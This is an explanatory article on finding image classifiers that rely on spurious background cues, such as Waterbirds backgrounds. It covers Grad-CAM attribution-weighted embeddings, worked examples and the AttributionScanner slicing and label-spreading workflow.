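# Attribution-weighted embeddings for detecting spurious background correlations in image classifiers

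## Classifiers that rely on the background, and the Waterbirds test

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "cow" or "camel". It learns from labeled pictures, but the labels don't show which part of the picture they refer to. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the grass predicts the label nearly as well as the animal does, and a network can mistakenly learn to recognize cows by the grass.

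The link between grass and "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but does not define the class. The cow's body is a core feature, which is a visual feature that belongs to the class itself. A classifier that relies on the grass works well on photos of cows in pastures but poorly on photos of cows on beaches.

Attribution-weighted embeddings help detect classifiers that rely on the background. They represent each image by the features the classifier used to classify it, so images classified using the same cue end up close together. A person can then look through a few dozen groups of similar images instead of thousands of individual ones. Much of the work on this fault, and on tools for finding it, uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of bird images.

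### Why training settles on the scene

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network to minimise its average error over the training images, with every image weighted equally. If 95 of every 100 images show an animal in its usual surroundings, a network that uses only the surroundings can classify those 95 correctly. Learning to recognise the animal as well can add at most five more correct answers.

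That alone does not explain why a classifier would rely on the scene, since a rule based on the animal could get all 100 right. The usual explanation is that the scene is easier to learn. A large network can fit its training data in many ways with almost the same error, and *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) points out that training typically finds one of the simpler ones. The colour or texture of grass is simpler to represent than a cow's full appearance. Another reason, given in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), is that backgrounds tend to fill much of the frame.

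Classifiers can also rely on cues other than the background. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another that detected pneumonia from markers that differed between hospitals. They explain that such faults survive testing because developers usually take their validation images (for tuning) and test images (for the final score) from the same source as the training images, so all three sets contain the same spurious correlation. Average accuracy therefore stays high until the classifier is given images from another source.

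### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds so that they could control the background. They cut out each bird from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with pixel-level outlines, and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The classifier has to label each bird as a "waterbird" or a "landbird". Waterbirds are seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. All other species are landbirds.

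Label and background together define four groups, a group being a set of images that somebody fixes in advance by label and cue. *ExMap* (2024) lists how many images each group has in each part of the dataset:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
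| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

In the training set, 95% of landbirds (3,498 of 3,682) are shown on land and 95% of waterbirds (1,057 of 1,113) on water. Labeling every image with water "waterbird" and every other image "landbird", without looking at the bird, would therefore get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right and the other 240 wrong.

In the validation and test sets, however, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the same rule would score 50% on the test images. The classes are still uneven in size, with landbirds making up 78% of the test set, so a program that always answers "landbird" gets 78%.

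Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because a validation set with the training proportions would have held only about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single mistake would have changed the accuracy for that group by seven points. They stress that a real project would normally split its data at random and have this problem. Testing is therefore easier on Waterbirds than on most datasets.

The four groups in Waterbirds are also not cleanly separated. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, a 2021 paper on removing shortcuts during training, reports that many of the original backgrounds are hard to tell apart. For example, some water scenes contain a very small body of water that mostly reflects the trees around it, so an image in a "water" group can look like forest.

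### Average accuracy against worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds using standard training, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a full set of group scores, which makes it easier to see how two such numbers can describe one classifier. The scores are for a concept-based classifier, which takes in an image as a collection of segments, on 1,000 random Waterbirds test images. The experiment also ran the classifier on images with either the background or the bird painted over in the image's mean colour.

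| Input | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual input | 97.6 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 98.2 | 84.7 |
| Bird only | 88.7 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 84.1 |
| Background only | 90.6 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 97.3 | 61.3 |

(The paper numbers its groups G0 to G3. Weighting the scores by the test set's group sizes, in the order used here, reproduces the reported averages to within half a point.)

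In the row for the usual input, the worst-group accuracy is 70.5%, for landbirds on water, and the average over these test images is 84.7%. If the test images had the same mixture as the training set, as they would in most projects, landbirds on land would count for 73% of the average and waterbirds on water for 22%, and the same four scores would average about 96.5%. The same classifier would still get three in ten landbirds on water wrong, but those birds would make up only 4% of the images.

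The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has little effect on average accuracy. It makes up 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier that got every image in the group wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy on data with the same mix of groups. Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar result when they stopped training their ResNet-50 after one pass through the data. Average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

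The choice of mixture also makes published averages hard to compare. Sagawa and colleagues weight their test averages by the training proportions, whereas Roder and Schweighofer report plain accuracy over the test images. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, Roder and Schweighofer get 93.6% overall and 74.9% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weights, which is another reason to prefer it here.

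Finding a group that the classifier fails on requires images it was not trained on. The fully trained ResNet-50 classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but scored only 60.0% in its worst test group.

The few training images with the unusual background still help. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 of them, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%.

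### Where a classifier fails, and which cue it uses

Worst-group accuracy shows where a classifier fails, but not which cue it uses. People easily confuse the two because a classifier's failures on Waterbirds often indicate the cue as well.

The classifier in the table labels 98.2% of waterbirds on water correctly, so a search for errors would overlook nearly all of these images, even though some of the correct answers depend on the background. Accuracy is still 97.3% with the bird painted over, but the classifier might use the scene only when there is no bird to see. Painting over the background instead shows that the scene also affects its answers when the bird is visible. Accuracy falls to 89.3% on waterbirds on water and rises from 77.0% to 84.1% on waterbirds on land, so the scene had been moving answers towards the right label in the first group and away from it in the second.

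I would not lean on the exact sizes of these shifts.

The masks separating the bird from the background came from the classifier's own segments, and the paper presents the exercise as a diagnostic rather than a benchmark.

Painting over parts of an image also requires a mask for every image, whereas computing an attribution map does not. The map scores how much each region of an image contributed to the model's decision, and it usually appears as a heatmap over the image. Grad-CAM, one of several methods for computing these maps, uses the network's internal feature maps and the gradients of a class score. If the heatmap highlights the lake and not the duck, the classifier probably used the lake.

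An attribution map covers only one image, but an auditor wants to know whether a fault is common. Grouping images automatically can help, but it requires a numerical description of each image. The network already produces one, called an embedding, which is the list of numbers it uses to represent an image internally. In ResNet-50, this list has 2,048 numbers. The network's last layer turns the embedding into a label.

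An ordinary embedding holds information about both the bird and the background, so two images with similar embeddings may share a bird, a scene or both, and the embedding alone does not show which of these produced the label. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on fixed embeddings from a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images. The classifier reached 60.2% worst-group accuracy when trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set, and 82.9% when trained on images with balanced backgrounds. The embeddings already contained the information about the bird, but the classifier trained on skewed data used it poorly. *HSFM* (2026) starts from the same idea, that the failure often lies in the decision rule applied to the features rather than in the features themselves.

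Slices are sets of images that a method finds because they share content or model behaviour. Unlike the four Waterbirds groups, they do not have to be defined in advance. Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices, usually to find where a model performs poorly.

A second common test uses CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrity faces. The classifier has to identify hair colour and may use the rest of the picture to do it. Sagawa and colleagues used the classes blond and dark, with only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) used grey and not grey.

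The grey-hair classifier was 98.03% accurate. Xuan and colleagues, whose system builds slices from attribution-weighted embeddings, found several slices with 100% accuracy in which the attribution maps highlighted the mouth and eyes instead of the hair. Ranking slices by error would not have put these at the top, because they contained no errors.

A classifier can also have low accuracy on a slice even though it used the right feature, and Xuan and colleagues treat that pattern as a possible sign of wrong labels in the data. Another possible cause of low accuracy is that the model hasn't learned to recognise the classes. Roder and Schweighofer tested three large general-purpose models on Waterbirds without training them on it. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, 38.0% for SAM 3 and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, which they had told to ignore the background. These scores alone don't show whether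 the backgrounds caused the errors or the models couldn't reliably recognise a guillemot as a waterbird.

All the group scores above require a background label for every image. Waterbirds has these labels because its makers chose the backgrounds. For other datasets, a person would have to add them, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues call impractical when the dataset is large. Delzer and Bender likewise find that such labels are rarely available. Models that describe images in words could do some of the labelling, but Xuan and colleagues warn that these models make mistakes in specialised fields.

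Labelling a cue is expensive, and an auditor has to suspect the cue before labelling it. Background is an obvious candidate for birds, but few people would think to check whether a hair-colour classifier relies on mouths. In their Waterbirds test, Xuan and colleagues had the experts set aside what they knew about the backgrounds and work from the original images and the trained network.

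## Building an attribution-weighted embedding

Building an attribution-weighted embedding requires only a trained classifier and an image. A program runs the image through the classifier, computes an attribution map for the prediction, and uses the map to weight each region's contribution to the embedding. Xuan and colleagues designed their version for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which apply small filters across the whole image in successive layers.

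### From feature maps to one list of numbers

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds 2,048 numbers, one for each channel, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. In an idealised bird classifier, one channel might respond to rippled water and another to a hooked beak. The 49 values of a single channel make up a feature map, which shows where in the image the pattern appears. Below, F_ij is the list of 2,048 numbers in the cell at row i and column j, and F_ijk is the number for channel k in that cell.

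An ordinary ResNet-50 then applies average pooling. It adds up the lists from all the cells and divides by N, the number of cells:

F_avg = (1/N) Σ_ij F_ij

This average is the ordinary embedding, and every cell has the same weight in it. If a bird covers 6 of the 49 cells, those cells have 12% of the weight and the background has the other 88%. These proportions are the same whether the classifier relies on the bird or the background.

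An attribution-weighted embedding starts from the same grid but takes its weights from an attribution map. Building one with Grad-CAM takes four steps. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a short paper on the method, gives the formulas for the first two.

1. Choose a class and take the network's score for it, y. This is the raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every F_ijk, which is how fast y would change if that number rose slightly. Then average the gradients over all cells to get one weight per channel: α_k = (1/N) Σ_ij ∂y/∂F_ijk
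2. In each cell, multiply the channel values by the channel weights, add up the results, and replace any negative total with zero: L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k F_ijk)
3. Divide by the sum over the whole map, so that the weights add up to 1: W_ij = L_ij / Σ_ij L_ij
4. Take the weighted average of the cells: F_W = Σ_ij F_ij W_ij

The result has 2,048 numbers, like the ordinary embedding, so the same software can process either. If the map were uniform, every weight would be 1/49 and F_W would equal F_avg.

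Grad-CAM software usually enlarges the map to the photograph's size for display, so a program that starts from the displayed heatmap has to shrink it back to the grid. Xuan and colleagues do this with linear interpolation.

The calculation discards the total strength of the attribution map and the positions of the cells. Because step 3 divides by the sum, the weights show how the evidence is divided among the regions but not how much of it there was. Step 4 adds up the cells, so if the same duck appears on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, the features and weights move with it and F_W hardly changes. This is useful for finding a shared cue, and it differs from clustering the attribution maps themselves, where position matters.

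### Why the weights measure evidence

The Grad-CAM formula can look arbitrary, but in a network like ResNet-50 the weights have a simple meaning. There, the output layer multiplies each number in the pooled embedding by a fixed weight w_k, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The score for the class is therefore

y = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/N) Σ_ij F_ijk

Changing the order of the sums gives

y = b + (1/N) Σ_ij e_ij, where e_ij = Σ_k w_k F_ijk

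e_ij is the evidence that one cell supplies for the class, and the score is the average of e_ij over all cells plus the constant. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used this property to draw heatmaps before Grad-CAM existed. Its method, class activation mapping (CAM), plots e_ij, the weighted sum of the feature maps at each cell.

Grad-CAM arrives at the same quantity through the gradients. Each F_ijk enters the score once, multiplied by w_k/N, so its gradient is w_k/N in every cell. The average over cells is also w_k/N, and step 2 then gives

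L_ij = max(0, e_ij) / N

Dividing by the sum cancels N:

W_ij = max(0, e_ij) / Σ_ij max(0, e_ij)

So each region's weight is its share of the positive evidence for the class. *Grad-CAM* gives α_k and w_k as equal for networks where CAM applies. With the averaging used here, they differ by a factor of 1/N, which cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to 1. For such networks, a program can read the w_k from the output layer instead of computing gradients.

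The embedding leaves out cells with negative evidence, because they get a weight of zero. Suppose a network labels a waterbird in a forest "landbird". The cells showing the bird may well count against that label, and if they do, F_W describes only the forest. This is the right description for an auditor who wants to know what caused the error, but it no longer shows that the picture contained a waterbird.

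A cell can also raise a class's score without affecting the prediction. Many two-class networks compute a score for each class and predict the class with the higher score. A cell that adds 5 to both the "waterbird" and "landbird" scores doesn't affect the prediction, but a map computed from the "waterbird" score alone gives it a large weight. Computing the map from the difference between the two scores fixes this, because whatever a cell adds to both cancels out. The derivation still holds, with w_k now the difference between the two classes' output weights.

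### A worked example with four cells

In a simple example, an image is divided into a grid of four cells, and the network has two channels, one for birds and one for water. The bird fills one cell, which holds (1, 0). The other three cells show water and hold (0, 1). Average pooling gives (0.25, 0.75), regardless of how the output layer uses those numbers.

Suppose two classifiers share these features and differ only in the output layer that computes the "waterbird" score. One multiplies the bird channel by 7 and the water channel by 1. The other multiplies the bird channel by 1 and the water channel by 3. They give the picture the same score:

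7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 2.5

1 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.5

An auditor could not tell from the ordinary embedding or the score that one classifier relies mostly on the bird and the other mostly on the water.

The weighted embeddings do differ. In the classifier that relies on the bird, the bird cell supplies 7 units of evidence and each water cell supplies 1. The weights are 0.7 for the bird cell and 0.1 for each water cell, so F_W is (0.7, 0.3). In the classifier that relies on the water, the bird cell supplies 1 unit and each water cell supplies 3. The weights are 0.1 for the bird cell and 0.3 for each water cell, so F_W is (0.1, 0.9).

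Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. For these two embeddings it is 0.34 / (0.762 × 0.906), or about 0.49. For the two ordinary embeddings it is 1, since they are identical.

An auditor usually has one classifier and many images, so it is more practical to ask which images end up close together. Suppose a second picture shows the same bird on a blank background. Its bird cell holds (1, 0) and its other three cells hold (0, 0).

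| | Average pooling, either classifier | Weighted, classifier relying on the bird | Weighted, classifier relying on the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on water | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Bird on blank background | (0.25, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine similarity of the two pictures | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

With attribution weighting, the two pictures are close together for the classifier that relies on the bird, because the same bird supplied most of the evidence in both, and far apart for the classifier that relies on the water. With average pooling, their similarity is 0.32 for both classifiers. A clustering algorithm such as k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, can therefore detect a difference between the classifiers that the ordinary embeddings don't contain.

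Weighting also exaggerates the evidence for the chosen class. Passing (0.7, 0.3) through the output layer of the classifier that relies on the bird gives a score of 5.2, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary embedding. This happens in any network of this type, since the cells with the most evidence for the class get the most weight. The exaggeration tends to separate images with different predicted classes. Two photographs of the same lake can end up far apart if the network labeled one "waterbird" because of the water and the other "landbird" because of a strip of trees.

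The example is simpler than a real network because each of its cells contains either bird or water. If one cell held (1, 1), any weight on it would bring both numbers into the embedding, even if the output layer used only one of them, because each weight applies to every channel in its cell. Such mixing is normal in ResNet-50. A cell of the last layer covers a patch 32 pixels wide, which often straddles the bird's outline, and the layers below it draw on a much larger part of the image. An embedding with nearly all its weight on the bird can therefore still contain information about the lake.

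### Predicted class or true class

Grad-CAM explains a network's output for one chosen class, which for a misclassified image could be either the predicted class or the true one. Xuan and colleagues use the predicted class. Using the true class instead would change the embeddings of about one in seven images for their Waterbirds classifier, which was 85.74% accurate, and about one in fifty for their more accurate hair-colour classifier.

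The predicted class suits a search for spurious correlations because its map shows the evidence behind the network's answer, and it also works on unlabeled images. The map for the true class shows whether the network found any evidence for the right answer. In the example of the waterbird in a forest that the network labels "landbird", if the map for "waterbird" highlights the bird, the network recognised something about it, but the forest outweighed it. If that map is empty or scattered, the network may never have learned to recognise this species, and removing the forest would not help much. Mixing the two kinds of map in one set of embeddings would be a mistake, because the distances between images would then partly reflect which kind of map each one had.

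### Which layer to use

The derivation above holds only for the last convolutional layer, where just pooling and a linear output layer separate the features from the score. This layer also has the lowest spatial resolution. On a 7 by 7 grid, a mouth or a distant bird may share a single cell with much of its surroundings.

One stage earlier, ResNet-50 has a 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 channels per cell. Grad-CAM works there too, and the finer grid separates small objects better. However, the gradients pass through more layers and vary from cell to cell, so averaging them only approximates each region's evidence. Features in earlier layers also tend to describe textures and parts of objects more than whole objects, which may help if the suspected cue is background texture.

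The map can come from one layer and the features from another if the program resizes the map to fit the features. Enlarging a 7 by 7 map to 14 by 14 spreads each weight over more cells but does not make the map more precise.

### Grad-CAM and other maps

Xuan and colleagues say that other attribution methods, such as CAM and RISE, could replace Grad-CAM. For ResNet-50, switching to CAM changes almost nothing, since the two maps differ only by a constant factor and by the negative values that Grad-CAM sets to zero. A program that uses CAM should also set negative values to zero. Otherwise, some cells get negative weights, F_W is no longer an average, and dividing by a total near zero can make the weights very large.

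RISE covers up random parts of the image many times and records how the class score changes. It needs no gradients or feature maps, so it works on a network whose inner workings are hidden, although the weighted average still needs the features. RISE is far slower than Grad-CAM because it runs the network thousands of times for each image, while Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. It also tends to give every region some positive score, which evens out the weights and moves F_W towards the ordinary average unless the program first subtracts a baseline.

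A longer paper from the same year with the same short title, *Grad-CAM* (2016), also tested two variants of the method. The first used the maximum gradient in each channel instead of the average. Its maps located objects less well, possibly because a maximum is more sensitive to noise. The second modified the backward pass to let only positive gradients through to places where the network is active. Its maps located objects slightly better but were less specific to the class. This would make them less useful for an attribution-weighted embedding, because a map that looks much the same for every class reveals little about why the network chose one of them. Neither variant makes any difference at the last layer of ResNet-50, where each channel's gradient is the same in every cell and has no further activation layers to pass through.

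How the network itself pools its features also matters. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* compared average pooling with max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each channel. Networks with max pooling classified images about as well, but their maps were worse at locating the objects. In the four-cell example, max pooling would turn the picture into (1, 1), even though water covered three times as much of it as the bird did.

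Stability also matters when choosing an attribution method, because a method whose maps shift with every small change to a photograph will scatter similar images across the embedding space. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) tests stability by altering images slightly and comparing the maps before and after on overall structure, the ranking of regions, and the overlap among the highest-scoring regions. It counts only images whose predicted class stays the same, since a map should change when the prediction does.

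Someone choosing a map for clustering would do better to compare F_W itself before and after the change than to rely on the ranking and the overlap. In the four-cell example, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 rank the cells in the same order as weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, with the bird on top both times. But the first set gives an embedding of (0.7, 0.3), while the second gives (0.28, 0.72), which is close to the ordinary average. Even a perfectly stable map can highlight the wrong region, so this comparison doesn't test how far Grad-CAM can be trusted to find the right one.

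### Empty maps

Sometimes no cell has positive evidence for the predicted class. For example, a network that gives "landbird" a score of −2 and "waterbird" a score of −5 predicts "landbird", even if every region lowered both scores. The Grad-CAM map is then zero everywhere, and step 3 divides zero by zero.

One solution is to give all cells equal weight, which turns F_W into the ordinary embedding for that image. This keeps the image in the dataset, but its position then depends on the whole picture rather than on what the network used. A program that does this should mark these images so that nobody later reads them as evidence of a cue. Another option is to leave them out of the clustering and list them separately.

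Computing the map from the difference between the two scores avoids most of these cases. If "landbird" wins, the average difference in evidence plus the difference between the two constants must be positive, so either at least one cell favours "landbird" over "waterbird" or the constants alone decided the answer. The map is empty only when no cell favours the winner, which means that the network gave a default answer.

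Nearly empty maps are harder to notice. If one cell is 0.001 and the rest are zero, dividing by the sum gives that cell a weight of 1, and the image looks like a very clear case of reliance on a single region. Storing each map's total before step 3 makes such cases easy to find and adds only one number per image.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which do not end in convolutional feature maps. They cut the image into square patches, often in a 14 by 14 grid, and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Their layers pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. The patch tokens still form a grid, so they can replace the F_ij in the weighted average.

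The weights are harder to get because many vision transformers compute the label only from an extra token that belongs to no patch. After the last layer, the patch tokens don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM returns an empty map for every image. The usual remedy is to take the tokens from before the last attention layer, where they still affect the score. The simple derivation doesn't apply there, because attention lies between the tokens and the score. It does apply to transformers that average the patch tokens and feed the result straight into a linear output layer.

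Other attribution methods use the model's attention weights. TransMM, for example, combines each layer's attention weights with their gradients to produce one score per patch. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) combines TransMM with a method based on feature gradients. The scores from any of these methods can serve as the embedding's weights once they are non-negative and add up to 1.

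Attention also makes the result harder to interpret. Each layer can copy information from any patch to any other, so by the last layers the token for a patch of water may contain information about the bird. A high weight on that token therefore doesn't prove that the network used the water.

### Checking an image's neighbours

If the method works, images that lie close together in the new space should have similar attribution maps. Xuan and colleagues tested this on their hair-colour classifier. For each image, they found the ten nearest neighbours in the ordinary embedding space, and again in the attribution-weighted space. They then measured in two ways how similar the image was to each set of neighbours.

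Feature similarity is the cosine similarity between the original, unweighted feature vectors. Attribution similarity compares the Grad-CAM maps using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much attribution must be moved, and how far, to turn one map into the other. Since a smaller distance means more similar maps, the test uses 1 divided by the distance. Unlike cosine similarity, this value can exceed 1.

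In the attribution-weighted space, feature similarity was 0.8987, comparable to its value in the ordinary space. Attribution similarity was 1.0659, higher than in the ordinary space. If all the distances were equal, that value would correspond to a distance of about 0.94.

The feature result is more informative than the attribution result. An ordinary space groups images by their unweighted features, which gives it an advantage on a measure of those same features, so the weighted space could easily have done much worse. The weighting evidently did not group faces that the network represents very differently. The higher attribution similarity is less surprising because the Grad-CAM maps were used to build the embeddings, but it confirms that the maps still influence the embeddings after averaging removes all position information.

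The attribution measure also has weaknesses. Averaging inverse distances gives a few nearly identical pairs a lot of influence. For example, two pairs of maps at distances of 0.1 and 10 have an average inverse distance of 5.05, while two pairs both at distance 1 have an average of 1. The Wasserstein distance also compares where the highlighted areas are, but not what they show. This does little harm on CelebA, because the standard version aligns the faces and the mouth is in nearly the same place every time. On Waterbirds, two maps could both highlight the top left corner, where one image shows a lake and the other a bird. A neighbour test on Waterbirds would also need to compare the content of the highlighted areas.

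Unweighted embeddings can also reveal spurious correlations. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examined those of another CelebA hair-colour classifier, trained in the standard way. Images that shared a spurious attribute lay close together, and the k-means clusters largely matched those attributes, with clusters such as women with blond hair, or young or bearded people without it. This is likely because training strengthens the features that help predict the label, so a cue the network relies on already takes up a large part of the embedding before any weighting.

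Such clusters show that the network represents an attribute, but not that the attribute affected its answers. Darbinyan and colleagues found the same gap between representation and use on Waterbirds. Weighting by attribution addresses this gap for cues in separate parts of the image, such as a lake behind a duck, but helps less with sex or age, which a network can detect from much of the face at once. Both embeddings come from the same grid of features, so producing both takes almost no extra computation. An image whose neighbours change sharply between the two is a good candidate for a closer look.

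## Clustering the embeddings and reading the groups

AttributionScanner, the system that Xuan and colleagues built, uses weighted embeddings to group images into slices. It places every image on a flat map using UMAP, an algorithm that reduces long lists of numbers to short ones, and then divides the map into slices using k-means. A person looks through the slices and marks a few where the classifier relied on the right or the wrong feature. The system then uses those marks to assign spuriousness scores to the other slices.

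### From embeddings to slices

UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours in the space of 2,048-number embeddings F_W, then arranges the images on a map so that linked images lie close together. The user sets the number of neighbours and a minimum distance, which limits how tightly the points may pack. Using fewer neighbours shows finer detail but preserves less of the broad layout. Xuan and colleagues used 20 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.05 for Waterbirds, and 5 neighbours and 0.01 for their hair-colour classifier.

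K-means starts from a chosen number of centres. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its images, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Xuan and colleagues raise the number of centres until every slice is coherent, which gave 46 slices for Waterbirds and 50 for hair colour. They make more slices than they expect to need, as does Domino, an earlier slice discovery method. An unnecessary slice takes the user a few seconds to review, but a rare cue inside a large mixed slice may go unnoticed.

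To measure coherence, the system averages the weighted embeddings in a slice to get a centroid, and then averages the cosine similarity of each image to that centroid. For a slice of n images:

C = (1/n) Σ_j cos(F_W of image j, centroid)

The slice passes if C reaches 0.8, a threshold that users can change. This check uses all 2,048 numbers, whereas k-means uses only the two map coordinates, so the check can detect a slice in which UMAP has put very different images side by side. It cannot detect when UMAP scatters one cue over several slices.

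Adding slices will always meet the coherence threshold eventually, because a slice with a single image has a coherence of 1. Passing the threshold is therefore no evidence that the classifier relies on a few distinct cues. More slices also mean fewer images in each. The Waterbirds classifier's unrounded accuracy, 85.73812%, equals 1,028 correct out of 1,199, so Xuan and colleagues apparently measured it on the validation images. If they clustered the same images, the average slice has 26, and one more error lowers its accuracy by almost four points. The hair-colour classifier's accuracy matches 19,475 correct answers on CelebA's 19,867 validation images, which would give about 400 images per slice.

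### What a flat map loses

At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, but more than 2,000 can in the 2,048-dimensional embedding space. If six slices all differ from one another to the same degree, UMAP therefore has to place some pairs farther apart than others on the two-dimensional map.

*UMAP* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, lists several weaknesses that matter here. The axes have no specific meaning. UMAP preserves short distances better than long ones, so two slices at opposite ends of the map may differ no more than two slices half as far apart. It can also produce clusters from pure noise, especially in small, noisy samples, and 1,199 images is not many. One precaution that takes little compute is to run UMAP several times with different random starting points and trust only the slices that recur.

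K-means regions in a plane never overlap, so clustering on the flat map lets the system draw each slice as a separate tile. An auditor who cares more about the slices than the picture could instead cluster the full embeddings, or a ten-dimensional version of them, and use the flat map only for display, though the tiles might then overlap.

### Why 0.8 is less strict than it looks

A cosine similarity of 0.8 is less demanding here than it would be over the full range of −1 to 1. ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero before its final pooling, so every number in F_W is zero or positive, and the cosine similarity between two such lists can't fall below 0.

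Even unrelated lists can have a high cosine similarity. If every number is drawn at random between 0 and 1, two long lists have a cosine of about 0.75, and each has a cosine of about 0.87 with the average of many such lists, so a slice of random lists would pass. Real embeddings are less evenly filled, so their baseline may be lower, but it will not be zero.

Comparing images with a centroid raises the figure further, because the centroid is an average of the same images. If the embeddings have equal length and an average pairwise cosine of c, then

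C² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) c

A coherence of 0.8 requires an average pairwise cosine of 0.64 in a large slice, 0.55 in a slice of five images, and 0.28 in a slice of two. Smaller slices therefore reach 0.8 more easily, and raising the number of clusters makes slices smaller.

A slice that mixes two cues can also pass the threshold. In the earlier example with four cells, one embedding was mostly bird, (0.7, 0.3), and the other mostly water, (0.1, 0.9). A slice split evenly between them would have a coherence of 0.86. Even if two cues have nothing in common (a cosine of 0), a slice can pass with 23% of its images on the second cue, as long as the rest are nearly identical.

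A better test would compare each slice with equally large random sets of images from the same predicted class. Subtracting the whole dataset's average embedding before computing the cosines also helps, since it removes what all the images share. The lowest similarities in a slice are worth checking individually, because an average hides a minority of images that don't belong.

### Reading a slice

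The user has three views of the slices. A table lists each slice's accuracy, the classifier's average confidence and, after the first annotation, the spuriousness score. A second view shows the photographs in a selected slice, with or without their Grad-CAM heatmaps. The third, the Attribution Mosaic, is the map itself, where each slice is a tile filled with a synthesised image that summarises what its members have in common.

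Xuan and colleagues make these summary images by feature inversion, which runs the network in search of a picture instead of a label. The program averages the weighted embeddings in the slice, takes the average of the slice's photographs as a starting picture, and changes the pixels until the network's embedding of the picture comes close to the target. A second term in the calculation discourages speckle. (The published formula maximises the distance to the target plus this term, but the method only makes sense if the program minimises them.)

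If the classifier relies on water for the images in a slice, the tile should fill with something like water. But the result can be hard to recognise, and some of what a viewer does recognise may come from the starting picture. CelebA's faces are aligned, so an average of a few hundred of them already looks like a face with hair before the program changes it. The heatmaps on the original photographs are therefore safer evidence, and the tiles are a quick way to choose where to look.

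The mosaic can also split each slice into four parts by true label and prediction, which helps when a slice has mixed results. For example, a slice where the classifier relies on forest may contain landbirds it labeled correctly and waterbirds it mislabeled, and the split view shows them separately.

Users can start by sorting the table by accuracy or spuriousness, or by looking for tiles in the mosaic that seem out of place. High accuracy with the heatmap on the wrong region suggests a spurious correlation, while low accuracy with the heatmap on the right region suggests wrong labels. After checking the photographs, users double-click the tile and mark the slice as "core" or "spurious" with a short description.

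### How one annotation spreads

AttributionScanner extends these marks by label spreading. *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, by Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, introduced this algorithm for datasets with only a few labeled points. It assumes that points probably share a label if they are close together, or if they lie in the same cluster or along the same curve. In the paper's illustration, the points form two interlocking crescents with one labeled point on each, and the labels spread along the crescents until every point has one.

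In AttributionScanner, the points are images on the flat map. The calculation has three steps:

1. Give each pair of images a weight that falls with their distance d_ij on the map: a_ij = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ²)
2. Divide by the total for each image, so that the weights of its neighbours add up to 1: T_ij = a_ij / Σ_k a_ik
3. Update the labels until they stop changing: Y(t+1) = α T Y(t) + (1 − α) Y

Y holds the user's annotations, with 1 for spurious and 0 for core, and Y(t) holds the estimates after t rounds. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each image's estimate depends on its neighbours' estimates rather than its original annotation.

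Xuan and colleagues run the algorithm using scikit-learn's *LabelSpreading* with its default settings, which set α to 0.2 and σ to about 0.16. Zhou and colleagues used an α of 0.99 in their experiments. A label that travels over three links is multiplied by α³, which is 0.97 when α is 0.99 and 0.008 when α is 0.2, so under the default settings short routes count for far more than long ones.

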